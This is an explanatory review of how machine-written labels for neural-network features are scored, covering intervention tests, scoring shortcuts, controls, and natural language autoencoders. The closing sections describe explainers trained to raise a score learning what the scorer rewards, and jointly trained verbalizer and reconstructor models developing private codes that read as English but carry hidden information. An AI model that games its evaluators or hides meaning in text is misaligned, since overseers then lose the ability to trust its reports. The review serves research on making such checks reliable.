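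For each feature, the researchers collected 40 passages on which it fires and cut each one off at the first token where it does. They gave ten to the explainer, Llama 3.1 8B, each with a list of the next tokens whose probability rose most when they turned the feature up. The explainer summarised these lists in a short label, such as "numbers". For scoring, the subject model continued each of the other 30 passages by up to eight tokens, once with the feature turned up and once without. The scorer, also a version of Llama 3.1 8B, read each text followed by the words "The above passage contains an amplified amount of", and the researchers recorded the probability it assigned to the label as the next words.

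Suppose the label "Asia" has a probability of 0.02 after an altered text and 0.001 after the unaltered one. The difference between the natural logarithms of these probabilities is ln 20, or about 3.0. Subtracting corrects for labels that are likely after almost any text, and for prompts that may already be about the feature's subject. A score of zero means that turning up the feature made the label no more likely.

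Scores are comparable only if the researchers push every feature equally hard, because a strong enough push makes almost any feature look easy to explain. Adding the same number to every feature does not solve this, because the same addition can swamp one feature's prompts and make no difference to another's. Paulo and colleagues therefore define an intervention's strength by how far it moves the model's predictions. They use the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

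Σ p(t) × log( p(t) / q(t) )

where p(t) is the unaltered probability of token t, q(t) is its altered probability, and the sum runs over all tokens. If two tokens start out equally likely and the intervention makes them 90% and 10% likely, the divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. For each feature, the researchers adjusted the push until the divergence was within about 10% of a chosen target. This equalises the size of the change but not its quality, since a fluent turn towards a new subject and a rise in unrelated tokens can have the same divergence.

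The researchers compared the score against two baselines. In one, they replaced the SAE with an untrained one whose 131,072 features pointed in random directions. In the other, they kept the real features but shuffled the labels among them. Real features with their own labels scored higher than both baselines at layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B. Scores for real features also rose in later layers, but random features stayed hard to explain in those layers, so being close to the output is not enough to produce a good score.

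At layer 32, features with high intervention scores tended to have slightly lower fuzzing scores. The two scores graded different labels, one written from a feature's effects and the other from the texts on which it fires. The pattern is therefore about features, and does not mean that making a label better at predicting firings makes it worse at predicting effects. The pattern was weak or absent at some other layers. In the early layers, nearly all intervention scores were low.

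The "reputation" feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, is easier to label by its effects than by the texts that activate it. It activates where a word related to reputation is likely to come next. Many kinds of sentence lead up to such a word, and describing them all would mean describing much of how the model predicts it. Paulo and colleagues expect this difference to matter more as subject models become more capable, because the calculations leading up to a feature may become too hard for an explainer to follow while some features' effects stay easy to describe. This would help a checker who is weaker than the network, but only with features whose effects are simple.

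### Labels written from the output

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compares two ways of showing an explainer what a feature does. VocabProj takes the model's last step, which normally turns activations into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and applies it directly to the feature's direction. This single matrix multiplication gives a list of the tokens that the feature would promote or suppress if no other layer acted on it. TokenChange, unlike VocabProj, intervenes on the model. The researchers hold the feature at a high value on 32 random prompts and record which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini writes a label from the list of tokens.

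One feature in the paper fires mainly on sentences about competition in business and finance, but turning it up makes the model write about war. A description based on only one of these observations would mislead a reader. Together, they suggest a feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

To test the labels, the researchers had the subject model continue open-ended prompts such as "I think" with the feature turned up, then did the same with two random features. A judge, again GPT-4o mini, picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. For one group of features in Gemma 2 2B, the judge was right 49% of the time with labels written from the texts that activate a feature most strongly, 57% with VocabProj labels and 55% with TokenChange labels. The first kind of label was usually better for predicting which texts activate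 a feature, and labels that drew on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests.

These success rates are modest. If the judge recognised some features and guessed on the rest, 57% would mean it recognised about 35% of them, and 49% would mean about 24%. Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the test fairly noisy. It is also lenient, since the wrong answers come from unrelated features, so the label "conflict" would probably be enough to pick out the war feature's texts. A feature with no natural vocabulary, such as the sentence counter OpenAI imagined, would be hard to describe by either method.

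In the same work, the researchers took 1,850 features in Gemma 2 2B that never fired in a sample of text. They built prompts from what the two methods indicated about each feature and got 576 of the features to fire. The token lists were more effective than the labels. Of the 576 features, 73% fired on a prompt consisting of the marker that begins every text and one token from the lists, while only 12% fired on a sentence that a language model had written from the label.

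### Replacing Texas with California

Interventions can also test a level 3 claim about how several parts of a network work together. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The model might work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas, or it might have memorised a link between the two cities.

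The researchers traced the answer with an attribution graph, a diagram of the features that were active on this sentence and how strongly each influenced the others. They draw these graphs from a substitute network with 30 million features. The substitute is easier to read than Claude but only approximates it, so the graph is a hypothesis. In this graph, a group of Dallas features activates a group of Texas features, which combines with features for capitals to promote "Austin".

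The researchers had named and grouped the features before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features in Claude itself, the Texas features weakened and Claude named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for saying a capital, Claude continued with something other than a capital. They then ran the sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the corresponding California features. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones in the original sentence, Claude answered "Sacramento".

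This is better evidence than if the network had only stopped saying "Austin", because many kinds of damage could do that, but few would make it name the capital of California. The test also doesn't require anyone to judge whether a passage sounds more like its label, because the hypothesis predicts a single word and anyone can see whether it appears.

The result also depends on where researchers intervene. In another experiment, Claude wrote a rhyming couplet whose second line ends in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. Suppressing them there and adding a feature for "green" changed the prediction for the last word, but doing the same at other positions had no effect. A checker who tried only those other positions would have concluded that the features didn't affect the last word.

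### States the network never enters

An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce, and its behaviour there may be poor evidence of how it normally works. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by setting them to a negative multiple of their original value, although such features are never negative in ordinary use. They also found that swaps needed a larger push when the replacement was not a US state, and they suggest that these replacement features fit less naturally into the mechanism at work in the original sentence. A big enough push still changed the answer, so success at high strength is weaker evidence that the network normally uses a feature in that way.

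Removing a part raises the same difficulty, because something has to take its place. Setting an activation to zero or to its average can create a combination of values that never occurs otherwise. Copying a value from another input, as Huang and colleagues did, guarantees that the neuron can take that value, but not that the value ever occurs alongside the other activations. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) proposes another kind of replacement and reports that it gave more causally faithful results than earlier methods when reading a model's predictions from its intermediate layers. The result depends on the replacement, so the claim has to specify which one was used.

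A partial remedy is to test each feature at several intervention strengths. Paulo and colleagues repeated their scoring at several KL targets, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues gave the judge texts written at four strengths. If the effect that a label predicts appears under a weak intervention and grows steadily as the strength increases, it is less likely to be an artifact of the intervention.

### Backup routes and built-in agreement

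If an intervention has no effect, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may be doing the same job. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. If the shortcut had been stronger, Claude might have kept answering "Austin" with the Texas features suppressed, and a checker might have wrongly rejected the claim that it uses them. In GPT-2 XL, Huang and colleagues saw effects from neurons in the middle and later layers only when they changed several consecutive layers together. This could be because the layers duplicate one another's work or because the work is divided into many small contributions.

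Testing parts in combination can reveal a backup, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Even a dictionary of 16,000 features has about 128 million pairs, so a checker needs some idea of where to look and may have to get it from the explainer.

The opposite error is to count agreement that the method guarantees as evidence for an explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the activations in a range of layers at fixed values, so some effects within that range must match the graph whether or not the graph is right. They acknowledge this and treat changes in Claude's actual output as the most important evidence. A checker who saw only a count of confirmed predictions would also need to know how many could have failed.

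### One effect, several explanations

More than one label can fit the same real effect. If turning up a feature fills the text with words about war, the feature might stand for war, for conflict in general, or for a dramatic style of writing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels written from inputs with labels written from outputs for 100 features, all of which had labels that passed both of their tests. The two labels were similar in 41% of cases. In 23% one was a broader version of the other, in another 23% they described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13% they had no clear relation.

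The Texas swap has the same gap, though a narrower one. The result fits the claim that the features represent the state of Texas, but it would also fit features that carry only what Claude needs to find the capital. If the features represent the state, replacing them should also change Claude's answer when the question is about the governor or the largest city. Checkers could require an explainer to name such a case in advance, where its label and the closest alternative imply different outputs.

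### Who reads the result

A person or model must also judge the text that an intervention produces. Paulo and colleagues used a scorer with 8 billion weights to read continuations of at most eight tokens. That is enough to detect more words about reputation, but probably not to detect that a model had begun to choose a different proof strategy or leave out an inconvenient fact.

A stronger scorer would notice more, but then the checker has to trust the scorer. *Automating interpretability with agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an agent that turns features up and down as it investigates them and can revise a label when the effect is not what it expected. In those experiments, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced both the explanations and the evaluations. If it misreads a certain kind of text, it could make the same mistake in both roles, and the score would not reflect the error.

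A prediction as definite as "Sacramento" avoids the problem, because anyone who can read the answer can check it. But such predictions are hard to get. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from those successes. They write that even in these examples they captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

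## Control experiments on the scores themselves

Researchers can test a score by removing something it should depend on and checking whether the score falls. The simplest way is to give each feature another feature's label. Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing and detection scores passed this test, falling from around 0.75 to 0.51, so the scorer was using information in the labels. But it is hard to judge how good 0.75 is without knowing what a method that ignores the label could reach on the same texts, or how labels for an untrained network would score.

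### Rules that never read the label

Neuronpedia is a public website that stores SAE features with their labels and test results. In the preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (30 October 2026), Chen re-examined Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests for 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. Each test has 25 short texts with some tokens marked. In twenty of them the feature fires, and the software marks the tokens on which it fires most strongly. In the other five the feature doesn't fire, and the software marks tokens at random.

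The layout of the texts reveals the answers. The software cuts each text on which the feature fires to 17 tokens around the strongest firing, which falls on the ninth token, the middle one, in 91.3% of cases. It places the marks in the other texts with a random number generator that it restarts from the same point each time, so they always land in the same places and almost never in the middle. A rule that checks only whether the ninth token has a mark reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models used as scorers, which had read the labels, averaged 0.838.

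A rule that only counts the marks works nearly as well, scoring 0.969. Texts on which the feature doesn't fire have 3.6 marks on average, compared with 1.9 for the others. Chen calls such rules explanation-free because they depend only on how the software built the test items, not on the label or the words of the text.

Other versions of the software have different cues. EleutherAI's current pipeline no longer centres its 32-token texts by default, but it marks the 25th token in every text on which the feature doesn't fire and in only 4.3% of the texts on which it does. A rule that rejects any text with a mark on that token therefore has a balanced accuracy of about 0.98. In newer Neuronpedia tests on a Gemma model, the strongest firing can be anywhere in a 127-token text, and the centre rule drops to 0.552. Counting marks still scores 0.981 there, compared with 0.794 for the language models,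 although this comparison covers only 12 features. Detection shows texts without marks, so none of these rules can be used on it.

There is a limit on how well any such rule can do:

highest balanced accuracy = ½ × (1 + TV)

TV (total variation distance) is the largest gap between the two groups of texts in how often the software produces a given kind of marking. For rules that look only at the 25th token, TV is 1 − 0.043 = 0.957, which gives the 0.98 above. If the marks in both groups followed the same distribution, TV would be zero and every rule of this kind would score 0.5. The software could achieve this by giving each text on which the feature doesn't fire the marks from a random text on which it does. Chen worked out this remedy but did not build a test that uses it.

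The 0.979 depends on marks that Chen had to reconstruct, because Neuronpedia doesn't record which tokens it marked. Chen rebuilt the marks from the software's public code and had to infer which version the site had used. If the software had scattered the marks at random, the centre rule would score 0.880, and its lead over the language models could be due to chance. The counting rule is safer because it doesn't depend on where the marks fell.

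### Knowing only which text is active

OpenAI's simulation tests have a different weakness. They mix a neuron's strongest passages with random ones, so a scorer gets some credit for recognising which passages contain a firing, even if it has no idea which token is responsible. Chen measures this credit by splitting the correlation into two parts:

r = r_w × √(1 − η²) × √(1 − η̂²) + r_b × η × η̂

The first part comes from differences within texts, and r_w is the correlation between real and predicted activations after subtracting each text's average. The second part comes from differences between texts, and r_b is the correlation between the texts' real and predicted averages. Here η² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions.

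In the earlier two-text example, the real activations were (0, 0, 8, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). The texts average 1.6 and 0, each 0.8 away from the overall average, so the variation between texts is 10 × 0.8² = 6.4 out of a total of 57.6. η² is therefore one ninth, and η is about 0.33. A rule that identifies the active text but predicts the same number for all five of its tokens scores exactly η, the highest score possible for any rule that gives every token in a text the same value. Of the 0.90 that the scorer got in that example, just under 0.80 came from variation within texts and about 0.11 from variation between them.

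For 400 of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL neurons, η averages 0.288, while GPT-4's simulated activations have an average score of 0.160. Someone who knew each passage's average activation, and nothing about its tokens, would have scored higher than GPT-4. OpenAI's files list each neuron's five strongest passages first, and a much simpler rule, predicting activity on those five and nowhere else, scores 0.227. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in that order, so it can't have used this shortcut, and Chen thought of the rule only after seeing the data. Still, a score of 0.2 on these passages doesn't require knowing which tokens matter.

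Chen gave the same labels and passages to Jev, a commercial model that picks from a list of answers instead of writing text. Jev scored 0.197, 0.037 more than GPT-4. When the scores are split the same way, 0.027 of that lead comes from telling active passages from inactive ones, and only 0.010 from finding the right tokens.

### Whether scorers use the shortcuts

The test items contain shortcuts, but the direct evidence mostly suggests that the language models didn't use the centre mark. For the first 50 features on Neuronpedia, Chen found 16 items per scorer on which the centre rule gives the wrong answer, and each of three scorers got at least 14 right. Sixteen items are too few to settle the question, though. It is harder to rule out that the models used the number of marks, because features on which counting works well also tended to get higher scores from them, with a rank correlation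 of about 0.3.

Chen also built cleaner test items for 49 features by cutting web text into 64-token pieces, with the strongest firing at a random position. On these items, the best rule that always picks the same position scored 0.015. Jev scored 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with shuffled ones, and 0.285 of the 0.331 came from within texts. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.194 with the real labels and 0.019 with shuffled ones. So labels help a scorer find the right tokens, and simulation can measure this when the items don't reveal where the feature fires.

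Jev's average on Neuronpedia's own texts was 0.478, well above 0.331. The shortcut may not explain the whole difference, because Neuronpedia's texts are also shorter and include fewer on which the feature doesn't fire. The order of the features changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the two sets. In a test planned in advance, Chen did not find that the shortcut had reordered features, but the test could easily have missed a moderate effect. On artificial scores, it detected the shortcut only once the shortcut made up about 60% of the mix.

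Published comparisons between features may therefore still hold, but the level of a score means little unless it is compared with the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. The shortcut is a bigger problem when someone trains a model on these items. Chen trained a small scorer on Neuronpedia's texts, and it reached 0.526 on features it had not seen. The same model trained with the labels left blank reached 0.438, which is 83% of that score. On the cleaner texts, the scorer trained with labels fell to 0.193. An explainer trained to raise its score could learn similar flaws.

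### Labels that are too broad or too narrow

Shuffled labels are an easy control for a score to pass because they are nearly always completely wrong, whereas real mistakes are often partly right. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo.

| Label | Recall (share of firings covered) | Precision (share of predictions that are right) | Overlap: pictures with both, divided by pictures with either |
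|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

When the correct label is "pet", the broader label "animal" gets the same recall, and the narrower labels "dog" and "cat" get the same precision. Only the overlap is highest for the correct label alone.

The researchers turned this into two tests of 18 ways to calculate a score. They started with a correct label, represented as the list of inputs it applies to. In the missing-labels test, they removed about half the list at random. In the extra-labels test, they doubled the list by adding random inputs. They ran both tests on real image and language models and on idealised neurons. A method passed if its score fell by more than 0.001 for over 90% of neurons in both tests. Only five passed, including overlap and ordinary correlation over randomly chosen inputs.

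Balanced accuracy, the measure behind the fuzzing and detection scores above, failed, detecting the extra inputs only 54% of the time on real neurons. It misses them because most features fire rarely. Suppose a feature fires on 100 of 100,000 texts, and its label covers those 100 and another 100 on which it doesn't fire. Half of the label's predictions that the feature will fire are wrong. But the label is right on all 100 texts that activate the feature and on 99.9% of the rest, so its balanced accuracy is 0.9995. Testing equal numbers of active and inactive texts doesn't help, because a random sample of 100 inactive texts has only about a 10% chance of including one of the mistakes.

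OpenAI's mix of top and random passages has the same effect on correlation. Correlation detected the extra labels for 99.9% of real neurons when the inputs were random, but for only 60% when half the inputs were those that activated the neuron most strongly. Oversampling these inputs brings the score closer to recall, which doesn't penalise a label for being too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that this explains why Huang and colleagues found so many errors in OpenAI's best labels.

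Random additions are an artificial kind of mistake, but the researchers got essentially the same results with real broader categories. They also compared the methods on neurons whose meaning they knew, such as those in the last layer of an image classifier, where each neuron stands for one category. They measured how reliably each method scored correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect and about 0 is guessing. Correlation over random inputs did best at 0.88, compared with 0.80 for balanced accuracy and 0.66 for correlation over top and random inputs.

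Using only random texts would fix the problem, but a scorer would have to read 100,000 texts to see the feature in the example fire 100 times. At Paulo and colleagues' prices for Llama, detection for 100,000 features would then cost about $588,000 instead of $588. Adding texts that nearly fit the label is cheaper, but the result then depends on who chooses them.

### A network that has learned nothing

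Another control is to score labels for a network with random weights, which has no learned computation for them to describe. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of such networks, using a wide range of sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models, and several ways of randomising the weights. The SAEs' features often got scores similar to those from the trained models.

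This is probably because patterns in the text persist after it passes through random weights. The word "dog" enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, so a later layer will still respond to it somewhat consistently. An SAE can find a direction that fires on "dog", and the label "fires on the word dog" would then be true and score well.

A high average score is therefore no evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned, let alone anything it uses. This is a serious problem for anyone who uses the average to measure how well people understand a network. The labels may still be correct, because a level 1 claim about when a feature fires can be just as true of a random network. The kinds of features in trained and random networks may also differ, because two dictionaries can have equal average scores even if one mostly has features for single words and the other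 has features like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which fires on several languages and on pictures. A random network seems unlikely to produce a feature like that. Heap and colleagues recommend measuring how abstract features are and routinely comparing scores with those from a randomised network.

Intervention scores may do better here, since they depend on how a feature affects the output. Paulo and colleagues' comparison with random directions doesn't test this, because they randomised the SAE and left the network intact.

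### Scoring the same feature again

The choice of texts was a problem before language models wrote any labels. In the BERT experiment mentioned earlier, the apparent meaning of a direction changed with the collection of texts. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, who reported the experiment in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), traced the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to the texts, since any common collection covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences.

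Five years later, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured how much the collection of texts and other choices affect machine-made scores. They used two subject models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B, and aimed for about 250 features in each experiment. They changed one thing at a time: the collection of texts (four, from general web text to code), the random draw of texts (five), the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini) and the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). For comparison, they also scored three SAE designs.

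Their measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation:

ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

The variance within features is how much one feature's score changes when the researchers repeat the test. If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance within them is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75, which the researchers count as good, while anything below 0.5 is poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when repeated scores of one feature differ as much as the scores of different features. The table gives the results for Pythia first and Apertus second. Purity, a fourth score, measures whether the texts with the strongest activations are the ones that express the label's concept.

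| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Wording of the label | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

Most scores were stable when only the wording changed, but almost none were when the texts changed. Some variation between collections is legitimate, because a feature for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia. But the top ten features by simulation score on one collection of general web text overlapped with the top ten on another such collection less than two random sets of ten would. For one feature, five random draws led to nearly identical labels, but the simulation score ranged from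 −0.18 to 0.73.

Van der Ben and colleagues then estimated how much of the variation in scores each choice accounts for. SAE design accounted for 3% or less in seven of the eight combinations of score and model, and for 15% in the eighth, the detection score on Apertus. The paper's main text and appendix give somewhat different percentages, but in both, the four testing choices together account for far more of the variation than SAE design does. So when one paper reports a better score for a new SAE than another paper reported for an old one, the difference may come only from how the SAEs were tested.

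The problem may be less general than it appears from the table, for two reasons. First, averages over more than 150 features should barely change between random draws, but the average simulation scores in the first four draws were 0.21, 0.27, 0.52 and 0.08 on Pythia. The pattern was nearly the same on Apertus, an unrelated model, with averages of 0.15, 0.21, 0.46 and 0.09. Each draw seems to have had something in common across features and models, perhaps a random seed that put the texts in a similar order. If so, some of the instability comes from this set-up. Second, the study's simulation instructions call for one number per text, while OpenAI's scorer predicted one per token.

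The researchers call fuzzing unreliable across all conditions and advise against using it alone. Their fuzzing scores averaged between about 0.52 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. When nearly every feature scores close to chance, scores vary little between features, so the ICC will be low even if the measurement noise is modest. Paulo and colleagues got a median of 0.76 with other models and another set-up, so fuzzing might be more reliable there. Fuzzing was also the steadiest of the four scores when only the random draw changed, though its reliability was still poor. The low ICC for paraphrases is a more specific warning that small changes in a label's wording can move its fuzzing score by as much as scores differ between features.

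Van der Ben and colleagues point out that reliability is different from validity. A score can be the same every time and still measure the wrong thing.

### Scoring a feature without a label

A low score can come from a problem with the label, the scorer or the feature. *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2026) isolates the feature by leaving out the label. In its intruder test, a person or a language model sees five short texts, four on which the feature fires and one on which it doesn't, and has to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The four texts have marks on the tokens where the feature fires, and the fifth has about as many marks on random tokens, so counting marks should not help much.

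The two researchers took the test themselves on 105 features from SmolLM2, a model with 135 million weights. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% of the time when the four texts came from the strongest tenth of the feature's firings. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on about one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. The researchers were right more often than Claude, which they took as a sign that language models weren't relying on convoluted patterns that people can't see.

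Across features, fuzzing scores correlated more strongly with the human intruder results (0.77) than detection scores did (0.48). Van der Ben and colleagues found detection more reliable, so the score that changes least from one test to the next may not be the one that best reflects what people can recognise in a feature. However, the two studies used different models and set-ups, and no one appears to have measured both properties on the same features.

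A second method needs no large language model. It works like embedding scoring but replaces the label with texts that activate the feature. Its scores correlated with the human results about as well as the language models' intruder scores did (0.78 and 0.75), but only after the researchers trained the embedding model for the task. Before training, the correlation was 0.42.

Neither method uses a label, so neither can show that a label is right, but both help to explain why a label scores badly. If people can spot the intruder and the label still scores badly, the problem is probably the label or the scorer. If they can't, the feature may have no pattern that people can see in its texts. With a more capable explainer, it would also be worth looking for features where the AI finds the intruder reliably and people do no better than chance, because people could not label those features again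 for themselves.

### Controls to publish beside a score

Chen proposes a minimum standard for counting a score as evidence about a label. The scorer must beat the best explanation-free rule on the same items, and shuffling the labels must bring it down to that rule's level or below. The other studies add controls for different failures:

| Control | What it can expose |
|---|---|
| The same test with shuffled labels | A scorer that does well without the right label |
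| The best explanation-free rule on the same items | Test items whose layout gives away the answer |
| The within-text part of a simulation score | A scorer that knows which texts are active but not which tokens |
| The same label made broader and narrower | A test that can't notice a label of the wrong breadth |
| The same network with random weights | A score that reflects patterns in text rather than anything learned |
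| A second random draw and a second collection of texts | A score that depends on which texts came up |
| An intruder test | A feature with no visible pattern to label |

Most of these controls take little effort. Explanation-free rules need no language model, and shuffled labels only double the work of scoring. The random network takes the most effort because researchers have to train another SAE on it. For repeated draws, van der Ben and colleagues suggest an ICC of at least 0.5 and an overlap between the top-scoring features of at least twice what chance would give. They stress that meeting both thresholds does not make a score valid.

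The test items also need checking. Chen recomputed activations for Neuronpedia's texts and compared them with the stored values. The typical correlation was 0.98 with the marker that normally begins every text but only 0.08 without it, because the first word then took up most of the SAE's activation. Chen also found that EleutherAI's current software uses the same random seed to choose texts for the explainer and for the test. As a result, the explainer had already seen 10 of the 50 test texts for every feature, so part of a label's score came from texts the label was written to fit.

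## What happens when explainers are trained or selected to score well

Selection can inflate a label's score even when the explainer has seen none of the test texts. When researchers write several labels for a feature and keep the one with the highest score, they favour both good labels and labels that happened to score well on the test texts.

### The best of 100 labels

Suppose a label's score is the sum of its real quality and an independent error, each following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is typically about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, so the highest-scoring of 100 labels scores about 3.5 units above the average label. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average they contribute equally to this lead, and only about 1.8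 of the 3.5 units come from better quality.

An even split, which corresponds to an ICC of 0.5, is plausible. Most of the scores that van der Ben and colleagues tested fell below 0.5 when the texts changed.

Selection still helps in this example, because the winner really is 1.8 units better than the average label. Researchers can easily expose the error by scoring the winner again on new texts, where its lead will fall to about 1.8. But if the error repeats on new texts, as undeserved credit for a broad label would, the lead will stay at 3.5 and the retest won't expose the error.

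A more capable explainer could work out what the scorer rewards and vary its labels in that respect, which would make the error systematic. Suppose this raises the standard deviation of the error to 3, while that of the quality stays at 1. The highest-scoring of 100 labels now scores about 7.9 units above average, but only about 0.8 of those units come from higher quality, because quality accounts for a tenth of the variance. The winning score is more than twice as far above average as before, even though the winning label's gain in quality has fallen by more than half. Training that rewards high scores repeats this kind of selection at every step.

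### An explainer that beat its own training labels

Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used labels from Neuronpedia to train Llama 3.1 8B to label its own SAE features. They insert a feature's direction where the model normally receives a word, and the model writes a label without reading any texts on which the feature fires.

The researchers graded the results by simulation, with a scorer they trained using a method from Choi and colleagues (2024). On 1,550 features the explainer had not seen, two versions of it scored 0.45 and 0.46, slightly above the 0.43 for Neuronpedia's own labels. The explainer may have learned what the labels have in common and dropped some of their individual mistakes. But the scorer also learned from Neuronpedia's labels, so the two models may share wording patterns that raise the score without making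 a label more accurate. A scorer trained on other labels could help separate these possibilities.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained the explainer and the scorer together. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA), which Anthropic published in May 2026 and has used in audits of Claude, consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation into a text of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from the text alone, and the text scores higher the closer the result is to the original. An NLA therefore describes everything active at one point in the network, while an SAE label describes a single feature.

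The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the subject model. The researchers scale the activation, insert it into the verbalizer's instructions in place of a word, and ask for four or five snippets that describe it. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It reads the snippets, and a final learned step converts its last activation into a guess at the original.

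Training reduces the average squared distance between the real activation h and the rebuilt one ĥ, after scaling activations to length 1:

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. If guessing the average every time gives an error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the FVE is 0.7.

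The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression to predict the real activations from the verbalizer's texts. The verbalizer can't learn this way because it chooses words one at a time, and gradients can't pass through those choices. It learns by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely. In the NLAs for open models, the verbalizer writes several texts for the same activation, and training favours the ones that let the reconstructor rebuild that activation most accurately. This is the same kind of selection as in the first example, except that the scorer, here the reconstructor, is also learning.

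Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in this objective requires the text to be readable or true. In some early runs, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE went up. Two measures keep it in English. The first is a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably use to predict the next words. The verbalizer learns to write such lists from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activation from the list. The second measure limits how far the verbalizer drifts during later training by penalizing the KL divergence between its next-token probabilities and the ones it had after the warm start (Šekrst and Geld, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, 2026).

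The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. For Google's Gemma 3 27B, going from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. The explanations also became more informative. On five tests with known answers, such as working out a user's occupation from the explanation, scores improved during training for all three Claude models in the study. Some gains were small, such as the rise from 83% to 86% on a classification test for Claude Opus 4.6's NLA.

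### Searching for a private code

Two models trained together could also develop a private code, where the text looks like English but the reconstructor relies on patterns that mean something else, or nothing, to a reader.

To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the explanations, shuffled the order of their points and translated them into French, all of which should preserve their meaning. The FVE dropped only slightly each time, and the drop did not grow during training. Condensing the text to two or three sentences lowered the FVE substantially, as did removing claims that contradicted each other. The researchers consider these losses expected, since both changes remove information. But contradictory claims can't all be true, so the loss from removing them suggests that the reconstructor was getting some of its information from false claims.

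Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, expected to find a private code in a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B but didn't. When an outside model reworded an explanation, the rebuilt activation typically moved by only 2.1% of the distance between the original rebuilt activation and one rebuilt from an explanation of another conversation. Shuffling all the words moved it by 15.2%, so word order matters. About 5% of the rewordings moved it by more than 25%, and these can't be identified from the text.

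Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found private codes in a sandbox of artificial stories and marketplace scenes. Each text came from a template with slots for details, so the true content was always known. Dingeto changed one claim in an explanation at a time and called it grounded if the change worsened the reconstruction by more than a set threshold. A claim that is both grounded and false is a sign of a code, because the reconstructor is relying on words that don't mean what they appear to mean. Such codes developed in all five runs of standard training. In the affected slots, the share of grounded claims was 30 to 80 percentage points higher than the share of true ones.

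The researchers exposed the codes by swapping in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. In the coded slots, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop was not just because the new reconstructor was worse at the task. One code used a slot that the subject model had not yet processed when the researchers recorded the activation. The activation could not have contained that detail, so the verbalizer's claim about it was carrying other information to the original reconstructor.

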